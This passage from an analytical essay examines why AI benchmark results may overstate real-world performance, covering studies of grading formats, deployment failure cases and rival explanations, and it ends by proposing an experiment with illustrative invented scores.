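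For three subjects with varied answer formats, the team then tested what best predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models similarly. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by an AI model, was about twice as strong a predictor as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the team grouped the formats into just two categories, benchmarks with AI judges and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a subject no longer predicted closer agreement.

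This is good evidence that a benchmark's question format and grading method can affect its results as much as its subject does, but it can't show that benchmarks overstate real-world performance. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that needed human grading or more than one turn of conversation, so every benchmark in the study had much of the shared format. They also compared rankings, which stay the same if every model's score is 20 points too high. Nobody assigned formats to benchmarks at random, so other differences between the benchmarks may explain some of the pattern.

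Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, start from failures in use. They reviewed 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law, and sorted most of them into three kinds. In the first, systems did well on a measure that was a poor stand-in for the real goal. For example, one study found that about 40% of programs completed by GitHub's Copilot contained a known type of security weakness, however well such tools did on ordinary coding tests. In the second, an early benefit may not have lasted, as when students finished more assignments with AI but may have learned less. In the third, good average results hid poor ones for particular groups or hospitals.

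Replacing tests with human review would correct some errors but not others. A human expert who reviewed a student's essay could not tell whether the student would remember the subject a month later. Expert grading also would not correct errors that come from reporting only an average.

The review can't show how common any of these failures are, because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected cases in which something had gone wrong. Someone who collected only successes could make benchmarks look reliable. Several cases also involve older systems, such as a program that predicted healthcare costs and another that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, which have little in common with current AI models. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.

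### Rival explanations

Poor elicitation could make AI look worse in real settings than it is. Companies tune prompts and scaffolds for benchmarks, while an ordinary user may type one sentence. Better prompts and having the model do a simple check of its own files raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by about five points, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems maintainers found.

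But elicitation can't explain why the same code scored higher on the tests than it did with maintainers. If a better prompt made the agent write code that maintainers accepted, the gap would shrink for the new code, but the old code's test score would still have been too high.

Slow adoption and bottlenecks explain a different set of results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites data from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, who wrote more code with AI while their companies delivered software no faster. Suppose a new feature takes ten days, three for coding and seven for review, testing and approval. If AI halves the coding time, the company saves a day and a half, or 15%. A benchmark could measure the coding speedup accurately and still mislead readers about how much the company would gain.

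Bottlenecks like these may well account for much of the difference between coding scores and company output. But they don't affect the comparison of how tests and maintainers graded the same work, because nobody had to adopt a tool or wait for a release. These other explanations therefore weaken the evidence from company data more than the evidence from that comparison.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

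Existing studies have varied the grading or the instructions, but apparently not both together. A better experiment would give agents the same tasks with full and partial instructions, and have tests and people judge every result. Suppose it produced these invented scores:

| | Passed by tests | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 60% | 40% |
| Partial instructions | 50% | 38% |

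With full instructions, automatic grading overstates success by 20 percentage points. When details are removed, the success rate falls by 10 points when tests grade the work but by only two when people do. The other eight points would come from agents that made reasonable choices the tests did not allow. If the share of work people accepted instead fell from 40% to 20%, missing information would be a bigger problem than the test results had suggested. Neither half of the experiment alone could distinguish these cases.

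The researchers should use new, private tasks to prevent contamination, and write the partial instructions to match what real users send. Reviewers should not know which version of the instructions an agent had. They should review some finished human work, as METR's maintainers did, to show how strict the reviewers are. Running each agent in both a basic scaffold and a carefully tuned one would measure the effect of elicitation. The researchers could study the effect of task length by including whole projects alongside the same projects split into parts.

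The basic version need not be very expensive. With 100 tasks, two sets of instructions and four models, people would have to review 800 results. At 20 minutes each and $150 an hour, the review would cost about $40,000, plus building the tasks and running the agents. For one model, the margin of error on a 20-point gap would be about 9 points, which is small enough to establish that the gap exists but too large to detect a small change in it. Using four times as many tasks would halve the margin.

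Repeating the experiment with several generations of models would also test the explanation based on training. If companies mainly reward what programs can check, scores on tests with full instructions should rise faster than people's acceptance of work done from partial instructions. If AI judges can train models well on work that is harder to check, acceptance should start to catch up. Later rounds would need fresh tasks of the same kind, and researchers would need to rerun a few older models on them to separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks.
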